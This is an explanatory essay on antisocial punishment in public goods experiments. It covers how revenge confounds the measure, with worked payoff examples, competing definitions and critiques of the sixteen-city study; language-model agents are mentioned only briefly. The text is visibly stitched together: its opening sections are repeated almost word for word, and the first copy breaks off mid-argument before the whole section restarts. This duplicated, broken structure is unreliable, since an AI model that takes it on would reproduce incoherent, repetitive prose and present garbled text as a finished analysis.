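# Ruling out revenge when measuring antisocial punishment, in people and in language-model agents

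## What is antisocial punishment, and how does revenge get mixed into it?

Antisocial punishment is paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much to a shared project as the punisher did. Economists and psychologists observe it in laboratory games played for real money, where some people punish group members whose contributions benefit them. One possible explanation is revenge, in which the punisher was fined in an earlier round and is retaliating against the person who probably imposed the fine. If revenge accounts for most of the behaviour, antisocial punishment has little to do with hostility towards cooperation. Experimenters therefore design games in which revenge is impossible and measure how much antisocial punishment remains. The same problem arises with agents built on large language models, because an agent's input text can include a record of who punished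 it.

### The public goods game with punishment

The usual setting is a public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps tokens or puts them in a common pot that pays all members equally. The rules here are those that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used in sixteen cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Four anonymous players sit at computers, and each receives 20 tokens. A round then runs as follows:

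1. Each player decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to put in the pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed.
2. The computer shows each player what the others contributed.
3. Each player may assign between zero and ten deduction points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. All four decide at the same moment, and targets do not learn who assigned the points.

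The instructions tend to be neutral about what the third step is for. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) report that the instructions in the experiments they analysed never used the word "punish" and gave no reason for reducing anyone's earnings.

Write $c_i$ for the contribution of player $i$ and $p_{ij}$ for the points that $i$ assigns to $j$. Player $i$ then earns

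$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + 0.4\sum_{j} c_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

The terms are, in order, the tokens kept, the income from the pot (including the return on one's own contribution), the cost of punishing others and the losses from others' punishment. Contributing one token costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and brings the group as a whole 1.6. Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing and, in a single round, never punishes, because punishing can only reduce the player's own earnings.

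Suppose Anna contributes 20 tokens, Ben 16, Carla 8 and Dan 4. The pot holds 48 tokens and pays each of them 19.2. Anna then spends three tokens to punish Dan, and Ben spends two.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Points assigned | Points received | Final earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 20 | 19.2 | 3 | 0 | 16.2 |
| Ben | 16 | 23.2 | 2 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Carla | 8 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 31.2 |
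| Dan | 4 | 35.2 | 0 | 5 | 20.2 |

Dan earned the most before the punishment stage but falls below Ben after it. Anna gets nothing for her three tokens in this round, but she might get something later. If Dan contributes ten more tokens in the next round, her share of the pot rises by four.

### Antisocial compared with whom?

Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's. If the target contributed less, they call it punishment of free riding. If the target contributed the same or more, they call it antisocial, because the target behaved at least as prosocially as the punisher. The label depends only on the two contributions, so it doesn't show the punisher's motive.

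Other researchers use different definitions. Fu and Putterman, in their *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, compare the target's contribution with the group average. They call punishment "perverse" if the target is at or above the average and "normal" if the target is below it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues also use the term "perverse punishment", but in their data analysis they apply it only to punishment of the group's highest contributor. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, likewise describe antisocial punishment as aimed at those who contribute the most.

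The choice changes how the same act looks. The average contribution in the example is 12.

| Act | Target gave as much as the punisher, or more | Target at or above the group average | Target is the top contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan (4) punishes Carla (8) | yes | no | no |
| Dan (4) punishes Ben (16) | yes | yes | no |
| Dan (4) punishes Anna (20) | yes | yes | yes |
| Anna (20) punishes Ben (16) | no | yes | no |

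Dan's punishment of Carla is antisocial by the comparison with the punisher, because she gave twice what he did. By the group average, she is a low contributor and the punishment is ordinary discipline. Anna's punishment of Ben is antisocial by the group average but not by the comparison with the punisher. Oddly, the "same or more" clause also means that two players who each contribute nothing and fine each other both count as antisocial punishers.

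The choice between measuring antisocial and perverse punishment seems to matter little when comparing populations. Fu and Putterman recalculated the sixteen-city data both ways and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between a city's share of antisocial punishment and its share of perverse punishment. But some individual acts are still classified differently under the two measures, which matters here because revenge has to be identified act by act.

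The group average is better for predicting how targets respond. In one of Fu and Putterman's regressions on the pooled data, each token that others spent on punishing a player at or above the average went with a fall of about 0.33 tokens in that player's next contribution. For antisocial punishment, the fall was about 0.24. This makes sense because targets can compare their own contribution with the average, but not with that of a punisher they can't identify. Revenge is about the punisher, who knows both his own contribution and the target's, so comparing those two is more natural for studying it.

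### How revenge enters the count

At the end of the round, Dan has lost 15 tokens and does not know who fined him. He does know that he contributed 4 tokens and the others contributed 20, 16 and 8, so he can guess that whoever paid to fine him probably gave a lot.

In the real data this guess would usually have been right. Fu and Putterman calculate that a low contributor who received punishment in one of the more cooperative cities could have guessed with about 90% accuracy that the punisher had contributed more than she had. In the less cooperative cities the figure was about 75%. (This tells the target what sort of person did it, not which person.)

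In the next round everyone contributes as before, and Dan assigns two points to Anna and one to Ben. In that round's data, Dan gave 4 tokens and paid to punish Anna, who gave 20, and Ben, who gave 16. Punishing Anna is antisocial under all three definitions, and punishing Ben is antisocial under two of them. The data would be identical if nobody had ever fined Dan and he just disliked generous people.

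Dan may retaliate against the wrong person. Suppose he punishes Carla, who spent nothing on punishing anyone. She contributed more than he did, so the act still counts as antisocial. Dan contributed the least in his group, so the same is true of any revenge he takes, whoever the target is. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call retaliation by people who do not know who punished them "blind revenge."

Revenge can also be mistaken for punishment of free riding. If Anna now retaliates against Dan, her revenge is counted in that category because Dan contributed less than she did. So revenge can inflate both categories, and a count of antisocial punishment doesn't include all of the revenge.

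People do retaliate against those who punish them, and this is clearest in games with only two players, where the target knows who did the punishing. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a cooperation game. Players who had cooperated less than their partner were more likely to punish that partner if the partner had punished them in the previous round.

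Revenge is harder to measure in larger groups. Cinyabuguma and colleagues tried to estimate its share in two experiments with fixed groups of four, one lasting 10 rounds and the other 20. They counted punishment of a group's top contributor as revenge, or as an attempt to scare off a suspected punisher, if the person punishing had been punished in the previous round. Punishment that met this criterion accounted for 73% of the money top contributors lost to punishment in the 10-round experiment and 70% in the 20-round one. It made up 52% and 57% of the individual acts of punishment against them.

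I would not read these figures as the true share of revenge.

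## What is antisocial punishment, and how does revenge get mixed into it?

Antisocial punishment is paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as oneself to a shared project. Economists and psychologists observe it in laboratory games played for real money, where some people spend part of their earnings to punish group members whose contributions benefit them. One possible explanation is revenge, in which a person who was fined in an earlier round hits back at whoever probably imposed the fine. If revenge accounts for most of the behaviour, antisocial punishment has little to do with hostility towards cooperation. Experimenters therefore design games with little or no opportunity for revenge and measure how much antisocial punishment remains. The same problem arises with agents built on large language models, because an agent's input text can include a record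 of who punished it.

### The public goods game with punishment

The usual setting is a public goods game, in which each member of a group keeps tokens or puts them in a common pot that pays all members equally. The rules here are those that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used in sixteen cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Four anonymous players sit at computers, and each receives 20 tokens. A round then runs as follows:

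1. Each player decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to put in the pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed.
2. The computer shows each player what the others contributed.
3. Each player may assign between zero and ten deduction points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. All four decide at the same moment, and targets do not learn who assigned the points.

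The instructions can be neutral about what the third step is for. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) report in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* that the instructions in the experiments they analysed never used the word "punish" and gave no reason for reducing anyone's earnings.

Write $c_i$ for the contribution of player $i$ and $p_{ij}$ for the points that $i$ assigns to $j$. Player $i$ then earns

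$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + 0.4\sum_{j} c_j - \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} - 3\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

The terms are, in order, the tokens kept, the income from the pot (including the return on one's own contribution), the cost of punishing others and the losses from being punished. Each token contributed costs the contributor a net 0.6 tokens and pays the group 1.6 in total. Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing and, in a single round, never punishes, because punishing can only reduce their own earnings.

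Suppose Anna contributes 20 tokens, Ben 16, Carla 8 and Dan 4. The pot holds 48 tokens and pays each player 19.2. Anna then spends three tokens to punish Dan, and Ben spends two.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Points assigned | Points received | Final earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 20 | 19.2 | 3 | 0 | 16.2 |
| Ben | 16 | 23.2 | 2 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Carla | 8 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 31.2 |
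| Dan | 4 | 35.2 | 0 | 5 | 20.2 |

Dan earned the most before the punishment stage but falls below Ben after it. Anna gets nothing for her three tokens in this round. She might benefit later, because her income from the pot rises by four if Dan contributes ten more tokens in the next round.

### Antisocial compared with whom?

Herrmann and colleagues classify punishment by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's. If the target contributed less, they call it punishment of free riding. If the target contributed the same or more, they call it antisocial, because the target behaved at least as prosocially as the punisher. The label depends only on the two contributions and doesn't indicate the punisher's motive.

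Other researchers use different cutoffs. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, call punishment "perverse" if the target contributed at least the group average and "normal" if the target contributed less. Cinyabuguma and colleagues also use the term "perverse punishment", but in their data analysis they apply it only to punishment of the group's highest contributor. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, likewise describe antisocial punishment as aimed at those who contribute the most.

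The choice reclassifies some acts and leaves others alone. The average contribution in the example is 12.

| Act | Target gave as much as the punisher, or more | Target at or above the group average | Target is the top contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dan (4) punishes Carla (8) | yes | no | no |
| Dan (4) punishes Ben (16) | yes | yes | no |
| Dan (4) punishes Anna (20) | yes | yes | yes |
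| Anna (20) punishes Ben (16) | no | yes | no |

Dan's punishment of Carla is antisocial when her contribution is compared with his, because she gave twice as much. When her contribution is compared with the group average, he is simply punishing a low contributor. Anna's punishment of Ben is antisocial by the group average but not by comparison with her own contribution. The "same or more" clause also means, oddly, that two players who contribute nothing and punish each other both count as antisocial punishers.

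The choice of definition seems to matter little for comparing populations. Fu and Putterman classified the sixteen-city data both ways and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between a city's share of antisocial punishment and its share of perverse punishment. But the choice does change how some individual acts are classified, which matters for identifying revenge because revenge is a property of individual acts.

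The group average has an advantage for predicting how targets respond. In one of Fu and Putterman's regressions on the pooled data, each token that others spent on punishing a player at or above the average went with a fall of about 0.33 tokens in that player's next contribution. For each token spent on antisocial punishment, the fall was about 0.24. This makes sense, because targets can compare their own contribution with the average but not with that of a punisher they can't identify. The punisher, however, knows both contributions. Since revenge concerns the punisher, it is more natural to study it by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's own.

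### How revenge enters the count

At the end of the round, Dan has lost 15 tokens and doesn't know who fined him. He knows the others contributed 20, 16 and 8. If he asks himself who would pay to fine someone who gave 4, the obvious suspects are the people who gave a lot.

In the real data this sort of guess would usually have been right. Fu and Putterman calculate that a low contributor who received punishment in one of the more cooperative cities could have guessed with about 90% accuracy that the punisher had contributed more than she had. In the less cooperative cities the figure was 75%. (This tells the target what sort of person did it, not which person.)

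In the next round everyone contributes as before, and Dan assigns two points to Anna and one to Ben. An analyst looking at that round would call this antisocial punishment, because Dan gave 4 tokens and paid to hurt players who gave 20 and 16. The data for that round would be the same if nobody had ever fined Dan and he simply disliked generous people.

Dan contributed the least in his group, so any revenge he takes counts as antisocial punishment, even if he targets someone who didn't punish him. Carla, for example, spent nothing on punishing anyone, but she contributed more than Dan, so punishing her would still be antisocial. Cinyabuguma and colleagues use the term "blind revenge" for retaliation by people who do not know who punished them.

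Revenge can also be miscounted as punishment of free riding. This happens if Anna retaliates against Dan, because he contributed less than she did. So counting antisocial punishment can overstate hostility to cooperators and still miss some of the revenge in the game.

The clearest evidence that people react this way comes from two-player games, where the target knows who punished them. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* reports an experiment with such a game. Players who had cooperated less than their partner were more likely to punish that partner if the partner had punished them in the previous round.

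In larger groups, it is harder to tell how much punishment is revenge. Cinyabuguma and colleagues tried to estimate this for two experiments with fixed groups of four, one lasting 10 rounds and the other 20. They attributed punishment of the group's top contributor to revenge, or to an attempt to deter a suspected punisher, whenever the person punishing had been punished in the previous round. By this criterion, these motives accounted for 73% of the punishment dollars aimed at top contributors in the shorter experiment and 70% in the longer one, and for 52% and 57% of the individual acts of punishment.

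These figures probably overestimate revenge. Someone like Dan contributes little and gets fined often, so much of what he does will come one round after a fine, whatever his reasons. The categories also overlap. In the shorter experiment, 39% of the dollars came from people who met the revenge criterion but punished high and low contributors alike, which the paper treats as a mark of spite. In the longer one, it was 28%. The criterion also misses any grudge that lasts longer than a round, which lowers the figures slightly.

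### Why the motive matters

Anna loses three tokens when Dan fines her, whether or not he is taking revenge. The fine may also discourage her from contributing. In the 10-round experiment, Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that each dollar of punishment a top contributor received was associated with a drop of about 54 cents in that person's next contribution. Dan's motive matters for predicting what he will do in other situations.

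The two explanations predict different behavior when a player who has punished a high contributor joins a new group, with no memory of the old one. If he is generally willing to harm cooperators, he should punish high contributors from the first round, before anyone has fined him. If he was only reacting to a fine, he should leave them alone until one of them fines him, and he should never start in a group where no one else punishes. The remedy also depends on which explanation is right. Making punishers harder to identify might help a group of avengers, but it would do nothing about a person who resents cooperation itself.

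Some evidence suggests that social dispositions can carry over between settings. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, found that cooperative behaviour correlated across economic games in four countries, with more than 7,000 subjects, and was fairly stable over time. But they measured cooperation, and whether a taste for punishing cooperators carries over as well is a separate question. An experiment in which subjects hold unresolved grudges is poorly suited to answering it.

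The clause about memory matters because if Dan remembers his fine, he may take it out on the new group. Then we couldn't tell the two accounts apart even from his first-round behaviour among strangers.

### What a control can remove

Retaliation depends on information and opportunity, and experimenters can interfere at three points.

- Knowledge of past punishment. If Dan does not know that anyone fined him, or if nobody has yet had the chance, he has nothing to avenge.
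- The ability to aim at the punisher. Dan may know that he lost 15 tokens and still be unable to find Anna, either because he doesn't know she did it or because she is no longer in his group.
- The prospect of future rounds. Dan might punish Anna to stop her from fining him again, which only makes sense if they will meet again.

The last of these motives, deterrence, is easy to confuse with revenge because both lead people to punish someone they suspect of punishing them. A final round that everyone knows is final offers a partial test, since there is no later punishment to deter. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found less punishment of top contributors in the final round of their 20-round experiment than in earlier rounds, but no such difference in their 10-round experiment. Some of this punishment may therefore have been strategic, but the mixed results don't support a stronger conclusion.

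Four controls are in common use, separately or together:

- In a one-shot game people play a single round, so nobody has an earlier fine to avenge or a later round to protect, although a player can still strike pre-emptively at someone from whom he expects a fine.
- Perfect-stranger matching redraws the groups each round so that no two players ever meet twice, which puts an earlier punisher out of reach.
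- Label reshuffling gives players new numbers or screen positions each round, so that Dan cannot follow "player 3" from one round to the next.
- Hidden punisher identities leave the target knowing that a loss occurred but not who caused it.

Some of these remove more than one thing. Perfect-stranger matching removes both the earlier punisher and the chance to influence her later behaviour, so, as Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out, it cannot be used to separate retaliation from deterrence. Dan also still knows about the fine.

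These controls are common, including in studies mainly about whether punishment raises cooperation. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, note that most studies that found it does either shuffled the groups or hid the punisher's identity, and that punishment often provokes retaliation when experimenters lift those restrictions.

Any antisocial punishment that remains after successfully controlling for revenge needs another explanation. One possibility is resentment of generous people. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe a subject who said afterwards that he had punished high contributors to show disdain for their "goody goody" behaviour. Another possibility is rivalry. If Dan pays one token to reduce someone else's total by three, he gains two tokens relative to that person, and he may care more about being ahead than about his own total.

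Rivalry and revenge should at least have different victims. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* points out that revenge falls on those who punished earlier, who need not have the highest profits. In the example, a rival would punish Carla, who has the highest earnings of the other three, while an avenger would punish Anna, who has the lowest.

Rivalry does not seem to explain all of the remaining antisocial punishment either. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people play six one-shot games in which some targets stole money and others did nothing. In one game, punishment cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so it could not improve anyone's relative position. People punished harmless targets in that game about as readily as in the others.

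## Does hiding who punished whom stop revenge?

Hiding punishers' identities makes revenge less accurate but doesn't stop it. A player who loses tokens to an unknown punisher can still guess from the contributions who was responsible and punish that person in the next round. The largest study of antisocial punishment hid identities but kept the same four people together for the whole game, so some of the antisocial punishment it found may be revenge, though researchers disagree about how much.

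### The sixteen-city experiment

Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities, including Boston, Nottingham, Riyadh, Samara and Chengdu. They picked students of similar age and social background so that differences between cities would not simply reflect who signed up. Each group of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

The researchers kept the groups fixed to see whether different groups would settle at different levels of cooperation. This takes several rounds with the same people, which also gives players time to form grudges.

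Cities differed little in how harshly people punished free riders but greatly in antisocial punishment. Boston had the least, and Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most. In some cities, antisocial punishment was as harsh as punishment of free riders.

When punishment was available, average contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Contributions averaged 18 of 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In five of the sixteen cities, adding the punishment stage did not significantly raise contributions.

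Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people shun revenge where they trust the courts and the police, which would fit the rule-of-law finding. But a correlation across countries is weak evidence about motive, and antisocial punishment also correlated with a standard measure of how collectivist a society is.

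### Guessing who did it

Suppose you contributed nothing and the other three contributed 20, 18 and 2. At the end of the round, you see that you lost three tokens. Each deduction point takes three tokens, so exactly one person punished you, with one point.

You don't know who punished you, but you have some idea of how people behave. Suppose each of the two high contributors punishes a free rider with probability 0.6, the low contributor does so with probability 0.1, and they decide independently. The probability that the person who gave 20 punished you and the other two did not is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9. The other cases are calculated the same way.

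| Only punisher | Calculation | Probability | Probability given that exactly one person punished you |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The player who gave 20 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.48 |
| The player who gave 18 | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.48 |
| The player who gave 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.04 |

The last column shows each probability divided by their sum, 0.448. You can nearly rule out the low contributor, and the other two are about equally likely.

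If you knew who punished you, you could spend one token to do three tokens of damage to that person. If you have to guess, you need to spend about two tokens to do the same expected damage. So in this example, hiding the names roughly doubles the price of revenge, which should deter some people but still leaves revenge quite possible.

You could also punish both high contributors and be about 96% sure that one of them had punished you. You would then commit two acts of antisocial punishment instead of the one you would have committed with names visible. If enough people respond this way, hiding names could increase the number of antisocial acts that come from revenge.

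As the previous section reported, low contributors who guessed that their punisher had given more than they had were right less often in the less cooperative cities. One reason is that low contributors there punish each other more. Fu and Putterman looked at cases where someone could punish a below-average contributor who had given at least as much as they had. People punished in 28.5% of these cases in the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, and in 16.5% in the other eight. People who take revenge blindly should therefore punish the wrong person more often in the cities with the most antisocial punishment.

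### What reshuffled labels add

Even when names are hidden, a player can follow a suspected punisher from round to round if the labels stay the same. Kamei and Putterman explain in *In Broad Daylight* that experimenters therefore scramble the labels after every round to prevent vendettas.

Scrambling matters most when people change what they contribute. Suppose you suspect player 3, who gave 20 tokens in round 4, of punishing you. In round 5, player 3 gives 6 and player 1 goes from 6 to 20. You could still find player 3 if the labels were fixed, but with scrambled labels you see only that somebody gave 20 and somebody gave 6. If you punish whoever gave 20, you punish the wrong person.

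Scrambling players' positions on the screen achieves very little if they don't change what they contribute. When the others give 20, 18 and 2 in every round, a player can recognize each of them by their contribution. Blind revenge, as Kamei and Putterman describe it, relies on this because the avenger assumes that the same people keep contributing a lot. If all three give 20 every time, nobody can pick out a suspect, but someone who only wants to hurt a high contributor can punish any of them.

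It is unclear how much of this applies to the sixteen-city data. Herrmann and colleagues describe hiding identities but do not say whether labels changed between rounds. Kamei and Putterman treat scrambling as part of the standard design, so the experimenters may well have used it. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) reports a very similar game in Haifa, where student participants were told that the others' contributions would appear in a random order each round. Even if all sixteen cities followed the same procedure, a steady high contributor would still have been easy to recognise.

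### Measuring revenge with a regression

Herrmann and colleagues knew that their design allowed revenge, so they tried to measure it statistically. They tested whether people engaged in more antisocial punishment after a round in which they had received more punishment. A simplified version of the regression is

$$p_{ij,t} = \alpha + \beta R_{i,t-1} + \gamma c_{i,t} + \delta c_{j,t} + \varepsilon_{ij,t}$$

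where $p_{ij,t}$ is the number of points that player $i$ assigns to player $j$ in round $t$, $R_{i,t-1}$ is the total number of points that $i$ received in the previous round, $c_{i,t}$ and $c_{j,t}$ are the two players' current contributions, and $\varepsilon_{ij,t}$ stands for everything else. For antisocial punishment, the relevant cases are those in which $j$ contributed at least as much as $i$.

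The coefficient of interest is $\beta$. If it is positive, people who had just received more punishment also gave more punishment than others who contributed the same amount and faced targets who contributed the same amount. The controls for contributions are necessary because low contributors receive more fines and also can punish more people who contributed more than they did, which could by itself make $\beta$ positive.

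Across all sixteen cities together, the effect was positive and highly significant. City by city it looked like this:

| Effect of punishment received in the previous round | Number of cities |
| --- | --- |
| Positive, highly significant (p < 0.01) | 7 |
| Positive, weakly significant | 2 |
| Positive, not significant | 6 |
| Negative, not significant | 1 |

Fifteen of the sixteen estimates are positive. If there were no relationship in any city and each sign were a coin toss, at least fifteen would be positive about once in 4,000 times. So the association between receiving punishment and giving antisocial punishment is probably real and fairly general, even though the estimates for most individual cities are inconclusive.

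It doesn't follow that revenge accounts for most antisocial punishment. Consider two invented cities in which people respond to fines in exactly the same way:

| | City A | City B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antisocial points given after a round with no fine | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Extra points given per point received | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average points received in the previous round | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average antisocial punishment | 0.10 | 1.00 |
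| Share that is a response to fines | 50% | 20% |

A regression would find $\beta$ = 0.10 in both cities. But fines account for half of the antisocial punishment in City A and a fifth of it in City B, which has ten times as much. To calculate revenge's share of antisocial punishment from $\beta$, one also needs to know how much punishment people receive and how much they hand out when nobody has fined them.

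All of this assumes that $\beta$ measures only revenge, which is doubtful for several reasons.

Some people and some groups punish more than others, which could make $\beta$ positive even if nobody ever retaliated. In a group where everyone fines everyone, for example, each member gives and receives a lot of punishment. Controlling for contributions doesn't remove the problem, because two people can contribute the same amount and differ in how much they like to punish.

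Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, compared members of the same group in the sixteen-city data. Those who more often punished people contributing more than the group's median also tended to punish people below it more often. The correlation averaged 0.29 and was positive in every city, ranging from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. This is evidence that some people have a general taste for punishing, but it doesn't rule out revenge, because cycles of retaliation could also produce some of the correlation.

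They then ran a new experiment with 160 people in Sweden. In some rounds, another group member decided how much of your money to contribute. People mostly punished whoever had contributed too much of their money, and those who punished often in the ordinary game also tended to punish often in this one. These groups were fixed as well, so a grudge could have carried over between the two games. Still, people have an obvious reason to be annoyed when someone else gives away a lot of their money, and that reason has nothing to do with earlier fines.

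Rivalry and deterrence can also produce a positive $\beta$. A fine leaves its target poorer than the rest of the group, which gives a target who cares about rank a new reason to punish. People might also learn from a fine that punishing is something people do in this game.

The regression can also understate revenge, because it misses longer grudges and revenge against lower contributors. But the problems that make it overstate revenge seem more worrying, because they apply in every round and to every group.

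A better test, which wouldn't need a new experiment, would compare the same person's behavior after rounds with heavy fines and after rounds with light ones. This would control for stable differences between people, but it wouldn't rule out rivalry or deterrence. Fines still wouldn't be random, since people receive them for reasons that may also affect what they do next.

### The case against revenge

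*Punishment Strategies across Societies* disputes that revenge explains much antisocial punishment. Its first argument uses Herrmann and colleagues' city-by-city estimates. The effect of earlier fines was significant at the 5% level in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment (Samara and Seoul), but in five of the other eight (Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen). If revenge were driving antisocial punishment, one might expect the opposite pattern.

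Differences in sample size weaken this argument, because Samara and Seoul also had the most participants of those eight cities. The numbers of observations in Fu and Putterman's regressions imply that Samara had 152 participants and Seoul 84, while the other six had between 44 and 68 each. Members of each four-person group influence each other's behaviour, so the effective samples are smaller still, at 11 groups in Athens and 38 in Samara. With so few groups, an analyst could easily miss a real effect in Athens or Muscat.

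The pattern casts doubt on the more specific claim that cities differ in antisocial punishment because they differ in vengefulness. People in Boston seem to respond to fines, yet Boston has hardly any antisocial punishment, so something else has to explain why Muscat has so much more.

The second argument comes from the Haifa experiment, in which 192 students played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Some stayed in fixed groups, while others never met the same person twice. Spending on punishing cooperators did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In a regression much like the one above, which also controlled for the average contribution of the other two group members, punishment received in the previous round did not predict antisocial punishment in either condition.

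This test found no evidence of revenge in a place where cooperation was fairly low, about the level of Samara or Minsk. But only 18 groups were fixed, and each provides five pairs of consecutive rounds, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

A simpler comparison in the same paper also complicates its conclusion. In Haifa, 68% of players who had not been punished in the previous round punished nobody, compared with 48% of those who had been punished. Players who had been punished were 7 percentage points more likely to punish only free riders and 8 points more likely to punish both high and low contributors. In Zurich, from the sixteen-city data, the share who punished nobody was 26 points lower among players who had just been punished, and the share who punished only high contributors was 14 points higher. These comparisons don't control for contributions,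 so they have all the problems of the regression and more. But they suggest that people punish more after being punished, and that in Haifa much of the increase was not aimed specifically at high or low contributors.

For its third argument, the paper sorts people into four types by whom they punished: nobody, only those who gave less than they did, only cooperators, or both groups.

| | Boston | Athens |
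| --- | --- | --- |
| Punished nobody | 41% | 11% |
| Punished only free riders | 45% | 10% |
| Punished both free riders and cooperators | 10% | 55% |
| Punished only cooperators | 4% | 24% |

The 24% for Athens is 100% minus the other three figures, which assumes that the four types cover everyone, as they do in Boston. In Haifa, the share who punished only cooperators was 3% in the fixed groups and 5% in the changing ones. The paper therefore argues that most punishment of cooperators comes from people who punish anyone whose contribution differs from their own. These people gave about half of their tokens on average, so they don't look like free riders taking revenge on the people who fined them.

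But a person can punish in both directions and still be taking revenge in one of them. Someone who gives 10 tokens might fine a free rider because he gave nothing, and fine a player who gave 20 because she probably fined him last time. The classification would presumably put this person among those who punish both sides. It gives a good reason to doubt that antisocial punishers are mostly a separate group of embittered free riders, but it says little about why they punished cooperators. (Athens also fits the paper's general description poorly, since a quarter of participants is not a negligible group.)

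The choice of targets may be more informative. If people were retaliating against the most likely punisher, those who contributed nothing should punish those who contributed the most. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) found that in the sixteen-city data, except in Riyadh and Muscat, players at every level of contribution, including zero, punished those who gave nothing. They did so more often and more heavily than they punished those who gave everything. Herrmann and colleagues likewise report that in most cities antisocial punishment was lower the more the target had contributed. They suggest that some antisocial punishment was an attempt to get people to give more.

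This fits poorly with the idea that people take revenge on likely suspects. It also means that the "same or more" clause matters in practice, since some antisocial punishment is free riders punishing each other. But these averages combine rounds that followed a fine with rounds that did not. A person might usually punish fellow free riders but switch to high contributors after being fined, and the averages would not show the switch.

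*Punishment as a Means of Competition* also found no sign of revenge, in a game where people had another strong reason to punish. Eighty people competed for fixed prizes that depended on their final rank, and they could see how much everyone had accumulated. As in the sixteen cities, they did not learn who had punished them. In rounds 7, 8 and 9, the correlations between the punishment players had received and the punishment they gave were 0.12, 0.15 and −0.14, none of them significant. The paper lists the round 10 correlation as 0.85 and not significant, which can't be right with 80 people and is probably a misprint. Players who had fallen behind the others in earnings did punish more in the last two rounds.

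With 80 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant, so a modest amount of revenge could have gone undetected. The study also measured all punishment together, rather than antisocial punishment separately. It shows that competition can motivate punishment when the prizes reward rank, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary public goods games, where players earn more if the whole group does well.

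Herrmann and colleagues concluded that revenge was a likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most of their cities, though they also listed other possible motives, including a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders and a wish for everyone to behave alike. Their data support a narrower claim, that people who have just been punished tend to do more antisocial punishing. Some of this punishment is probably revenge. The critics have not shown that revenge is absent, but they have good reason to doubt that it explains most antisocial punishment or the differences between cities.

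### Punishment in the first round

Revenge can't happen in the first punishment round of a repeated game. When players decide whom to punish in that round, nobody has yet been punished, so $R_{i,t-1}$ is zero for everyone. Any antisocial punishment in that round must have another cause, even if the groups are fixed and the names are visible. Researchers can measure first-round antisocial punishment in data they already have.

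First-round punishment can still have motives related to revenge, since a player can punish pre-emptively, and people do seem to anticipate punishment. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* reanalysed the sixteen-city data and found that contributions jumped in the first punishment round, before anyone had punished. Among cooperators who never punished and those who punished only free riders, this jump was larger than the total increase over the remaining rounds. A player might also punish in the first round to deter others during the nine that follow.

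Another complication in the sixteen-city data, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, is that the same groups first played ten rounds without punishment. Players had therefore seen each other cooperate or free ride before anyone could punish. Someone might give nothing in all ten rounds and then give 20 once punishment became possible. A player who gave 16 might fine her for her earlier free riding if he could still recognise her, or fine her by mistake if he couldn't. Either fine would count as antisocial, but the motive would be a grievance from earlier in the game rather than revenge for a punishment. The Haifa experiment avoids this problem because its punishment rounds came first.

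Herrmann and colleagues, Eriksson and colleagues, Andrews, and *Punishment Strategies across Societies* give no separate figure for antisocial punishment in the first round. The closest published result is that cities that contributed less in the first punishment round later spent more on antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The cities therefore differed before anyone had been fined. People in some cities may have been hostile to cooperators from the start, or may have contributed less because they expected such hostility. But the result is also compatible with revenge, since low contributors tend to be fined and may then retaliate.

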